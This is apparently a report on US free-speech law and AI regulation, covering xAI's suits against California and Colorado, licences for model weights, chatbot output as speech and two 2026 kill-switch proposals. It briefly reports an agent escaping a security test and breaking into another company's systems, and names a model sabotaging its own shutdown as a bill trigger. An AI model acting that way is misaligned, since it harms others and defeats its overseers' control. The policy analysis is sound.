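The free speech claim matters most to other AI laws. xAI argues that commercial speech covers only proposals for a sale, *Zauderer* covers only misleading advertising, and AB 2013 must therefore pass strict scrutiny. xAI also says the law was partly aimed at "bias" in AI models, which would make the disclosures politically controversial.

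### Judge Bernal's ruling and the appeal

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on March 4, 2026. He found that xAI had standing but had not shown it was likely to win any of its claims.

On free speech, Bernal began with strict scrutiny, then concluded that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare AI models on the market. He rejected xAI's argument about bias, since the language it quoted came from a supporter's testimony and nothing in the statute requires disclosures about bias.

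Bernal did not go as far as California wanted. He seemed inclined to see the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, but thought the case differed too much from *Zauderer*, which involved a misleading advertisement. He therefore applied *Central Hudson* and decided it was too early to tell whether the law required more than necessary. He warned that xAI might have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" as the case developed.

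xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California answered that the summaries help consumers choose between models and are "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. At the hearing on November 18, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information ends.

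Popular AI found that the Ninth Circuit had not published a decision as of November 28. AB 2013 remains in force, and Bernal has paused the proceedings before him until the appeal is over.

Forrest's question is difficult because almost any fact about a product could interest some customer. One possible answer is that the state may require a company to disclose facts about what it sells, but not its opinions or information unrelated to the product. That would protect AB 2013 and leave SB 53's risk assessments in dispute.

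California has a second problem under *Central Hudson*, which requires a law to advance its purpose directly. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on one of her drawings. The summary might name a dataset and the years it was collected, but the law does not require a list of works. More general summaries weaken xAI's complaint about trade secrets, but they also make it harder for California to show that the summaries help anyone.

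### Which groups backed whom

No advocacy group appears to have changed sides between X's case and xAI's. EPIC supported California in both cases. EFF and FIRE supported X in 2024, but their reasons do not clearly apply to training data.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2024) objected mainly to the purpose of AB 587. Legislators knew that they could not order platforms to remove lawful posts, and an Assembly report called the law a first step towards getting companies to moderate or remove hateful content. Soon after it passed, the attorney general wrote to the platforms about their responsibility to fight election disinformation and said he would not hesitate to enforce the law. FIRE compared this to *Bantam Books* (1963), in which the Supreme Court stopped a Rhode Island commission from scaring distributors out of selling certain books.

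This is a strong argument against AB 587, but a wish to influence companies is not enough to condemn a disclosure law. Nutrition labels are also meant to encourage companies to sell healthier food. AB 587 was suspect because California wanted to influence decisions about lawful speech.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2024) based its argument on the privacy of editorial decisions, citing a 1980 ruling that protected Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, from having to reveal how it reached its conclusions. EFF helped write the Santa Clara Principles, standards for how platforms should explain their moderation to users, but the principles include a statement that they are not a template for legislation. EFF also objected that AB 587 informed the state about posts that platforms had left up, while the people who need explanations are users whose posts were removed.

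EFF asked the judges to limit their ruling to editorial disclosures, and noted that courts usually apply only intermediate scrutiny to consumer privacy laws. EFF's argument therefore helps xAI only if choosing training data is an editorial decision. Inserra would say it is. But ingredient lists are the standard example of a lawful disclosure, and xAI itself compared training data to ingredients when it argued its trade secrets claim before Bernal, according to Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026).

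The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024) argued in X's case that voluntary transparency had failed. Platforms had cut back their reports, and X had sued researchers who criticised it. EPIC wanted the court to require evidence that disclosure would deter speech, and said that X had only speculated about what the attorney general might do. The Ninth Circuit did not accept that approach, but Bernal assessed xAI's evidence in a somewhat similar way.

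EPIC was also one of the 28 organisations and scholars who joined LASST's brief for California in July 2026, but EFF and FIRE did not join. The signatories include Encode and the Secure AI Project, which sponsored SB 53, as well as child safety groups, an association of voice actors and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. Many of them had no obvious interest in how platforms moderate posts. The Knight First Amendment Institute filed its own brief for California, arguing that xAI has not shown an undue burden (Knight First Amendment Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

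xAI quoted the Supreme Court as defining commercial speech as speech that only proposes a transaction, but LASST rightly points out that the full sentence says the Court "usually" defines it that way. xAI also objects that it has no commercial reason to publish the summaries. LASST replies that drug companies have no commercial reason to list side effects either, which is why the law requires them to.

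The brief is less convincing on the state's interests. LASST lists consumer choice, public health, privacy and preventing the sexual abuse of children. It suggests that a summary might show whether developers trained a model on data linked to suicidal thoughts, but a high-level summary is unlikely to reveal that. The long list also makes it harder to tell Forrest where the state's power ends.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) makes the most direct safety argument. Its *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) argues that removing certain material from training data is probably the best safeguard against misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Outsiders cannot check whether a company has removed it unless the company describes its data. AB 2013's question about data cleaning might prompt a general answer, but a developer could satisfy it without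 mentioning weapons.

### Sorting the duties in AB 2013 and SB 53

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, to connect each disclosure to a product, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed subject. The Ninth Circuit's treatment of existing policies adds another category. Sorting the duties in the two California laws into these categories gives a rough forecast for each, assuming the court does not accept xAI's broadest arguments.

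| Duty | Type | Closest Ninth Circuit case | Likely test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2013: sources, size and dates of the data | Fact | *Stolfi*, upheld | *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson* |
| AB 2013: purpose of the data and reasons for cleaning it | Fact with some explanation | *Stolfi*, less closely | *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson* |
| SB 53: basic information about each new model | Fact | *CTIA*, upheld | *Zauderer* |
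| SB 53: reports of safety incidents to the state | Mostly fact | *Stolfi*, upheld | *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson* |
| SB 53: the company's safety framework | Policy | *X Corp.*, on terms of service | *Central Hudson*, perhaps *Zauderer* |
| SB 53: summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Judgment | *NetChoice* and the climate case, blocked | *Central Hudson* or strict scrutiny |

A safety framework is harder to classify than terms of service. Several large developers had published frameworks before California required them, so the law partly requires those companies to publish a policy they already had. But SB 53 also lists the subjects that a framework must cover and defines catastrophic risk, and a challenger would compare both to the categories in AB 587. California can reply that people disagree about what counts as hate speech, while nobody defends helping terrorists make a pathogen.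 That reply works for the definition of the harm but less well for its probability, on which experts disagree sharply, as they did about glyphosate.

The risk assessments are the part of SB 53 most vulnerable to legal challenge. The best defence is the Ninth Circuit's remark that a company might have to report risks other than exposure to disfavoured speech, such as the risk of a cyberattack. Unlike the glyphosate rule, SB 53 also lets the developer choose the wording, so a company that considers the danger negligible can say so. A challenger would answer that some of the danger comes from model-written text, such as instructions for making a weapon, and that the climate ruling blocked risk reports unrelated to harmful speech. SB 53's confidential reports to the state would be open to the same argument, since the assessments in *NetChoice* were not public either.

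A legislature could make this duty easier to defend in court by requiring developers to disclose facts instead of judgments. A developer would have to make judgments to state how likely its model is to help someone make a biological weapon, or whether its safeguards are adequate. The bill could instead require it to disclose which tests for that ability it ran, who carried them out, what the results were and which safeguards were in place at release. A judge could treat all of those as facts about a product, like the results of a car's crash tests.

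Under the safer version, readers would have to work out for themselves what the results mean, and a company that ran no tests would have nothing to report. A bill could also require developers to publish any risk estimates they have already made for their own use, since these would resemble the existing policies in X's case. Companies might then stop writing their estimates down.

What legislators say about a bill also matters in court. Committee reports on AB 587 gave X much of its evidence, while xAI's weak evidence about bias helped California before Judge Bernal. Sponsors of an AI law would be wise to discuss accidents and weapons and avoid saying they want models to express better views.

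SB 53 has another advantage over AB 2013 because it lets companies remove trade secrets from what they publish. Sokhansanj describes this as a safety valve that reduces the risk of a Fifth Amendment claim, though he accepts that it may also undercut transparency. If developers remove too much, the public would learn little from their disclosures, even if the law survived in court.

### The rulings and evidence to look for

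The reasoning in the Ninth Circuit's decision on xAI will matter more than the result. If the judges uphold AB 2013 under *Zauderer*, the factual duties in SB 53 will be fairly secure. If they decide that the summaries are not commercial speech and apply strict scrutiny, developers will have grounds to challenge nearly everything in the table. A ruling for xAI on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do much less damage to other AI laws, as Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* points out. The judges could also find that xAI has not yet produced enough evidence, which would send the question back to Bernal.

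The Supreme Court could supersede that decision in *Stolfi*. In March 2026 xAI (2026), which is not a drug company, filed a brief with the Court arguing against the Oregon drug ruling. A request to put that ruling on hold was still pending when LASST filed its brief in July. If the justices limited *Zauderer* to misleading advertisements, judges would have to apply *Central Hudson* or strict scrutiny to most AI disclosure requirements, and states would need evidence that each one was necessary.

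Some of that evidence already exists, since developers have been posting summaries since January. Bernal could compare OpenAI's very general summary with Anthropic's more specific one and ask whether Anthropic lost anything to its rivals by giving more detail. He could also ask whether business customers, who may be liable for copyright or privacy violations, used the summaries to choose a model. If a detailed summary influenced buyers and did not hurt the company that published it, California should pass even the intermediate test. If rivals copied the data sources and customers ignored the summaries, xAI would have the proof it lacked in March.

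## Can a government restrict the training or release of AI models?

Under SB 53, a large developer can release any model if it publishes the required documents and follows its own safety framework. Some legislators and safety advocates want stricter rules, such as a licence that developers must obtain before release, or an official who can order a shutdown. Governments can license a model as they license aircraft and medicines if it is a product, but if it is speech, a licence is a prior restraint, which American courts rarely allow.

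A rule might cover training a model, publishing its weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds), or what it tells users. The claim to constitutional protection is weakest for training and strongest for what a model tells users. The Supreme Court has not ruled on any of the three.

### Training

An AI company's lawyers would start with developers' choices about which data to use and which answers to reward. Inserra and NetChoice regard these choices as editorial judgment. In the 2011 case on Vermont's prescription records, the Supreme Court said that creating and spreading information are both speech. The Court has also protected the raw materials of speech, striking down a special Minnesota tax on newspapers' paper and ink in 1983. A limit on computing power that applied only to a few AI developers might look similar.

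The government would answer that training is a physical process in which thousands of chips do arithmetic for weeks, and that a limit on the number of operations applies regardless of what the data contain. In 1986 the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop that customers used for prostitution, because the closure law had nothing to do with books.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine how rules requiring government approval of AI models would fare in court. They conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write them in readable code and discuss them with each other. This supports a right to publish an algorithm, but running it is a different act, just as carrying out a chemical reaction is different from publishing a paper about it. Governments therefore have the stronger argument when they restrict training, unless a law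 bans training on particular opinions or singles out developers whose models express political views the government dislikes.

A law keeping training methods secret would be much harder to defend. Mark and Scher say that classifying AI research by law would be a classic prior restraint. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War and lost. Justice Potter Stewart, concurring, would have required proof that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

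In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar information, so no higher court reviewed the order. Mark and Scher point out that everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, while nobody had shown that AI could cause comparable destruction.

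### Publishing the weights

Courts treated source code as speech in *Bernstein* and *Junger*, and supporters of open models want the same protection for weights. Developers publish weights so that researchers can study, test and modify a model, and a ban on releasing them would stop that exchange.

In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, several legal scholars reply to critics of SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. They disagree about whether the bill was good policy but agree that the free speech objection to it was weak. They argue that model weights fail the Supreme Court's test for expressive conduct, which asks whether someone meant to convey a particular message and whether the audience would probably understand it. No human writes the weights, and experts needed months to interpret even part of a medium-sized model.

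Mark and Scher reach the same conclusion by comparing weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The panel in Bernstein's case left open whether object code is protected, because Bernstein had written source code, but Mark and Scher say the panel refused to protect it.

A ban on sharing music recordings would plainly restrict speech, even though nobody can read the numbers in a music file, so whether people can read a model's weights is a doubtful test of whether a ban on sharing them restricts speech. It matters more that weights, unlike a music file, contain no particular message that someone chose to express, and that people download them mainly to get work done. Courts have usually upheld controls aimed at what software does, as in the DVD case. In 2008 a federal judge in Arizona upheld charges against an engineer for unlawfully exporting nuclear simulation software,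 although he argued that code is speech.

The federal government has been cautious about restricting published weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting exports of the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it exempted models whose weights anyone could download. It abandoned the rule that May, days before companies had to comply.

### What a model tells users

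In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue that the First Amendment protects a model's answers. They rely less on the developer's rights than on users' rights to receive information and to use tools to express themselves. In 1965 the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad, though the foreign governments that sent it had no First Amendment rights. By this argument, a reader's right does not depend on who or what wrote the text.

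Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues the opposite in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). When a model produces text, he says, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating, because the model has no rights and the company usually has no idea what it will write. The Lawfare scholars give the example that ChatGPT can answer a question about the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, although OpenAI's engineers almost certainly cannot. They accept that users have rights, but think restrictions on those rights need only pass a lenient test, often intermediate scrutiny. The 1965 ruling makes that doubtful, since the justices struck down the propaganda rule without applying any lenient test.

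*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first case to test these arguments. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become intensely attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case on free speech grounds. It cited a long line of cases in which courts had rejected claims that films, songs or games caused a death, according to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*.

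In May 2025 Conway refused to hold that the chatbots' output was speech, writing that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (large language model) are speech, as Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters in *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit*. She let product liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. But she also held that the company could assert its users' right to receive what the chatbots wrote, according to Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*. Her heading on the speech question ended with "at this stage", which *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, treats as a sign that she might later have changed her mind.

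FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) urged an immediate appeal, arguing that early rulings on a new technology have outsized and lasting effects. FIRE objected that Conway had ignored the expressive nature of what models write. Its complaint about her short analysis is fair, but unlike a song, which is the same for every listener, a chatbot's replies are generated for one person, and nobody at the company chooses the words. The parties settled in January 2026, so the case produced no appellate precedent.

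Judges have been much more protective when a person uses AI to say something. Christopher Kohls parodied a campaign advertisement using an AI-generated voice that imitated Kamala Harris, then a presidential candidate. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (August 2025), Judge John Mendez applied strict scrutiny and struck down a California law restricting deceptive AI-altered material about candidates in the months around an election. He had already rejected a companion law, which required large platforms to block or label election deepfakes, because Section 230 overrode it.

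The two cases are compatible, because Kohls was expressing his own message, while Garcia's son was talking to a chatbot that wasn't conveying anyone's. Most uses of AI fall in between. A student who asks a chatbot to draft an essay is more like Kohls, while an AI agent that sends commands to other computers looks more like a machine at work. In 2000 the federal appeals court in New York let regulators require the seller of a trading program to register, because customers were supposed to follow its signals mechanically.

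The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling in *Chiles* will make it harder for states to classify chatbot conversations as conduct rather than speech. Colorado had argued that talk therapy is medical treatment, and eight justices disagreed. A state could reply that a chatbot, unlike a counsellor, is not a person with speech rights, but its users would still have theirs.

A rule that a model must refuse to explain how to make a pathogen depends on the content of the text, so it might have to pass strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher think it could pass. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching listed terrorist groups even peaceful skills such as conflict resolution, without requiring the government to show that the groups were about to attack the United States. But the Court stressed that the ban covered only help given to those groups or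 coordinated with them. A public chatbot answers anyone, so *Holder* supports the importance of the government's aim more than it supports a broad restriction on what models may explain.

### What the TikTok ruling adds

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the TikTok law in January 2025, assuming without deciding that the law affected speech. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny because the government's reason, stopping China from collecting sensitive data on some 170 million American users, had nothing to do with what people posted. It also accepted that Congress may act on reasonable predictions about national security before the harm happens. A government defending restrictions on AI models would mainly need the Court to accept the same reasoning.

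The ruling is less helpful to governments in other ways. It depended on a foreign adversary's control of the company, and the justices called their holding narrow. They did not rely on the government's other reason, that China might secretly manipulate what users saw. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, doubted that the law was content-neutral. A government defending an AI rule would do better to justify it by the risk of thefts, attacks and accidents than by the risk that models will spread harmful ideas.

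### A licence to release weights, tested twice

Suppose Congress required a federal licence before anyone released the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials would grant it if the release was "consistent with public safety". They would have no deadline, and applicants could not go to court. The Senate's proposed AI Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 uses the same threshold, according to Congress Docket, a website that summarises bills. The bill's text, as reproduced by Congress.wiki, also refers to open-source releases.

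If a judge decides that weights are speech, the licence is a prior restraint and lacks all three *Freedman* safeguards that the Bernstein panel applied. Officials could leave an application unanswered for years, whereas even the encryption rules that the panel rejected set a deadline for licensing officials. A refused developer could not go to court, and the government would never have to prove that the release was dangerous. The phrase "consistent with public safety" is also about as vague as the standard in Bernstein's case. The judge would strike down the licence without considering whether the model was dangerous.

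Mark and Scher suggest a way around *Freedman*. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a case about permits for events in city parks, the Supreme Court held that a permit system that ignores content does not need all of the *Freedman* safeguards. A threshold measured in operations ignores content. But the justices still wanted standards clear enough for a court to review, so the ban on lawsuits would remain a serious defect.

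The licence is more likely to survive if the judge treats the release of weights as conduct that only incidentally affects speech. Under intermediate scrutiny, preventing mass-casualty attacks is plainly an important interest unrelated to suppressing opinions. The law would still be vulnerable because it would cover a harmless weather model of the same size, and because officials could block any release by doing nothing. A judge might accept a licence but reject the unlimited delay. TikTok's owner, by contrast, could comply by selling the app.

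If the judge found no speech, the licence would need only a rational reason and would easily pass. The developer could still argue that the government had denied it due process (a fair procedure). Mark and Scher consider such claims a small risk for approval rules in general, but a total ban on court review would make the developer's claim much stronger.

Congress could improve the licence's chances under either approach with a few changes:

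1. Give officials a deadline, such as 60 days, after which the developer may release the weights unless the government has gone to court.
2. Allow a refusal only if specified tests show that the model gives substantial help with weapons or major cyberattacks.
3. Guarantee a fast hearing at which the government has to prove the danger.
4. Forbid officials to consider the opinions a model expresses.

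The third change may be more than the Constitution requires. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), on licences for sexually oriented businesses, the lead opinion did not make the city go to court itself, partly because a business that needs a licence has a strong reason to sue. A large AI company has a strong reason to sue too, but a university laboratory may not. For the second change, Mark and Scher suggest borrowing from companies' existing safety policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, to show that the tests are no broader than necessary.

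The government's best reason for acting before release is that nobody can recall a model's weights once others have copied them, so punishment afterwards comes too late. But a 60-day limit would favour the developer if the model's dangers took longer than that to find. Mark and Scher worry that agencies may be too slow for AI in any case.

### Two proposals from 2026

The House bill would instead let officials act after something goes wrong. Rozen (2026), in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reported that Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agent had escaped a security test and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large operators to be able to stop their systems. After a "covered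 incident", the secretary of homeland security could order an operator to slow or shut down its system. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day.

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the danger was foreseeable, imminent and large enough to count as catastrophic under SB 53. According to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge.

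| | Example licence | House bill | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the government can act | Before any release | After an incident | When catastrophe is imminent |
| Who decides first | A licensing official | The homeland security secretary | A federal judge |
| Who goes to court | Nobody can | The company | The Commerce Department |
| Until a court rules | No release | The order stays in force | No restriction |

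Under the House bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and if the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also petition the appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no end date for a shutdown order and no deadline for the court to rule. A judge who considered the order a restraint on speech would find that it lacks the safeguards *Freedman* requires.

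A judge might instead compare the order to a product recall. The comparison works well for two of the triggers the bill lists, a model sabotaging its own shutdown and a model causing at least ten deaths. It works less well for a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines as a system pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The definition mentions critical infrastructure but does not require any harm, so a chatbot that began campaigning for a political cause against its developer's wishes could qualify. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, says the power is for systems that can cause catastrophic harm. Writing that limit into the definition would make the bill much easier to defend.

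The bill would also let the secretary, after an incident, order a company to suspend accounts that the secretary identified as posing a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service. The secretary could use this power to cut critics off from a tool for writing and research. This clause is the part of the bill most likely to fail in court, and removing it would not weaken the shutdown power.

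The bill also has gaps. It applies only to operators that offer a system to others through an interface or hosted service and earn at least $500 million a year from it. Nobody can shut down weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that the breach began in a test of an unreleased model. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends, but it was still in committee in late November.

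Anthropic's draft would probably survive almost any free speech challenge, because the government would have to prove its case to a judge before blocking a model. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department and would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objects that the draft does not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk.

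The critics are right that the draft protects developers more than the Constitution requires. Courts upheld the TikTok law and the ban in *Holder* without proof of imminent harm. If judges treat model weights as conduct, Congress could let officials act on much less evidence than Anthropic proposed. Hashim attributes the draft's caution to how the executive branch has treated Anthropic, and a company in a legal fight with the Pentagon has reason to fear an official who can shut it down. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the parts that override state law.

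A compromise would let the secretary order an emergency shutdown that expires after a few days unless a judge extends it. Officials could stop a model that was causing damage, and the order would meet all three *Freedman* conditions if the government had to prove its case at the extension hearing.

The government may be able to delay a model's release without a statute. *Leviathan Waking*, Hyperdimensional's commentary on a 2026 executive order that set up voluntary testing, argues that Anthropic was formally free to release its Fable model without approval, but that common sense suggested otherwise. thezvi's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* applies the constitutional term "prior restraint" to this kind of informal control. Companies can challenge such pressure under *Bantam Books*, the 1963 ruling on book distributors. But a developer that wants federal contracts may prefer to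 wait rather than sue, and users who lose access to a model may never learn why.

### Cases that could decide the question

Another lawsuit over harm from a chatbot could let an appeals court decide the question that the *Garcia* settlement left open. The most useful ruling would separate the user's rights from the company's. If judges protected only the user's rights, a state could hold a developer liable for a badly designed product but could not stop an adult from asking about a controversial subject.

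No one can get a ruling on model weights until a government stops someone from publishing them. The outcome will depend heavily on who sues. A university researcher who releases weights alongside a paper would have a claim close to Bernstein's, and a group such as EFF or FIRE would look for a client like that. A company that releases a model to win customers would find it harder to show that the weights communicate anything.

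The evidence would matter as much as the legal doctrine. If controlled trials showed that people with an unrestricted open model got much further towards making a pathogen than people with only a search engine, a judge could uphold a narrow licensing requirement even under strict scrutiny. If the trials found little difference, a broad requirement would be hard to defend even under intermediate scrutiny, because the government could not show that the danger was real.

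## Colorado and California: how AI rules change before a court rules

American legislators have dropped several of their strictest AI rules without waiting for a court ruling. Colorado replaced its law on discriminatory AI five weeks after xAI sued over it. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have stopped developers from releasing dangerous models, and a year later he signed SB 53, which has no such ban. Nobody had sued over the California bills, so comparing the two states gives a rough idea of what a lawsuit adds to lobbying.

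### Colorado's law before the lawsuit

The Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home, insurance or medical care. Developers and deployers, the businesses that use the systems, had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". Deployers also had to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact. The attorney general could seek penalties of $20,000 per violation.

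Governor Jared Polis signed the law with "reservations", and weeks later he, Attorney General Philip Weiser and the bill's sponsor announced they wanted to revise it. Attempts to amend the law failed in 2025, and legislators only postponed it in a special session that August. Weiser said that month the law was "really problematic" and needed fixing.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 17, 2024 | Polis signs the Colorado AI Act |
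| August 2025 | The legislature moves the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026 |
| December 2025 | President Trump's executive order on state AI laws criticises the Act |
| March 17, 2026 | Polis's working group proposes a replacement |
| April 9 | xAI sues |
| April 24 | The Justice Department joins the suit on xAI's side |
| April 27 | A magistrate judge approves an agreed pause in enforcement |
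| May 14 | Polis signs the narrower SB 26-189 |

### What xAI and the Justice Department argued

xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) quoted both officials' criticisms of the law. Besides the free speech claim that Inserra supports, xAI argued that key terms were too vague, that the law violated equal protection, and that Colorado was regulating business in other states. xAI has no office in Colorado, but the law applied wherever an AI system affected a Colorado resident. The Supreme Court made that last argument harder in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms were elsewhere.

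The Justice Department made only an equal protection claim. It argued that the law compelled discrimination because a company liable for unequal outcomes would adjust its system's results by race or sex. Federal employment law has also prohibited some unintentional disparities since 1971, so a judge who fully accepted this argument would put much older civil rights laws in doubt.

The department's other argument was that the law permitted discrimination meant to increase diversity. The introduction to xAI's complaint quotes only the end of that exemption. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) gives the full wording, which covers systems whose sole purpose is "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool". That sounds more like advertising a job more widely than like choosing an applicant by race, which makes the exemption easier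 to defend than xAI and Inserra suggest.

### A pause that nobody had to win

Weiser did not contest the Justice Department's entry into the case, and the parties asked for a pause the same day. The order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, bars the attorney general from enforcing the law against, or investigating, anything that happens until 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction, which xAI had not yet requested. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same session.

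To get an injunction, xAI would have had to show that it was likely to win. Instead, it got similar protection through an agreement with an attorney general who disliked the law. The magistrate judge wrote that the pause "does not negatively impact nonparties". Job and loan applicants, whom the law was meant to protect, might disagree, but none of them was a party to the case.

The pause could outlast the old law by some time. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gave June 11 as xAI's deadline for seeking an injunction. Another reading of the order gives xAI 28 days after the attorney general adopts final rules, which are due by January 1, 2027. As of mid-November, the docket showed no request for an injunction. SB 26-189 takes effect on January 1, and only the attorney general can enforce it, so there may be no one able to enforce it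 at first.

### What Colorado removed and kept

SB 26-189 deletes the main preventive duties:

- the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination;
- deployers' risk management programmes;
- deployers' impact assessments;
- reports to the attorney general about discrimination risks.

People still have some rights when a company uses an automated system to make an important decision about them. The company must tell them beforehand. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain the system's role within 30 days. They can correct inaccurate personal data and ask for a human to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Developers must document a system's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data for the companies that use it. Ordinary anti-discrimination law still applies to the decisions.

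EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) objects that many of the industries likely to use these systems are exempt. For example, insurers that follow Colorado's existing rules on algorithms generally count as complying, and most healthcare providers have few duties. EPIC also notes that the changes may make some or all of xAI's claims moot.

Colorado's rewritten law removes most of what xAI called compelled ideology, but it does less to answer the argument that Colorado is regulating conduct in other states. It still protects Colorado residents, and it now also protects people elsewhere who seek jobs or services in Colorado. The new law also gives businesses more relief than xAI's speech claim required. For example, banks that use AI to screen loans no longer have to write impact assessments, although no bank had sued. Complaints about cost explain that change better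 than the First Amendment claim does.

### Did the suit cause the rewrite?

The working group's draft came out more than three weeks before the suit. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), the draft would have made developers liable for discriminatory results when customers used a tool as designed, and customers liable when they modified or misused it. The final law divides liability in much the same way. Polis had wanted changes since 2024, and the June start date gave legislators a reason to act before their session ended in May.

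The draft still had to pass, and earlier attempts had failed. According to xAI's complaint, nobody had introduced an amending bill by April 9, with about a month of the session left. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) described the suit as a sign of growing concern that the rewrite would not pass in time. Five weeks later, an amending bill had passed both houses by overwhelming majorities. Davis Wright Tremaine credits the working group, industry pressure and the litigation.

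The pause makes it harder to argue that the lawsuit influenced the outcome. Once Weiser had promised not to enforce the law, legislators could have left it unchanged and companies would have been safe for the time being, but they passed the bill anyway. The suit may have helped persuade doubters, but it probably contributed little to the bill's content. Colorado changed its law while a case was pending, as the federal government did with its encryption rules in January 2000. But Bernstein had already won rulings against the encryption rules, whereas no court ever ruled on whether the Colorado AI Act was lawful.

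The threat of a suit may have mattered earlier. Trump's December order named only one state law, Colorado's, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), so the working group finished its draft knowing that the federal government might sue.

### SB 1047 and its opponents

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. It required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. It also required them to be able to shut a model down, and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

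Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice (now Encode). They wanted a legal duty because companies' safety promises were voluntary.

Digital rights groups were less united. EFF's position was "support if amended", meaning it would endorse the bill only if the text changed. Other groups were more concerned about openness. In March 2024 the Center for Democracy & Technology had joined Mozilla in a letter urging the Commerce Department to protect open AI models. In August, Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, all supporters of open-source AI, wrote to Wiener with concerns about his bill. Developers who publish model weights feared they would be responsible for what other people did with those weights.

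Trade associations, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill. OpenAI said that Congress, rather than the states, should regulate frontier models. Anthropic, like EFF, first took a "support if amended" position, and wrote in August that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs.

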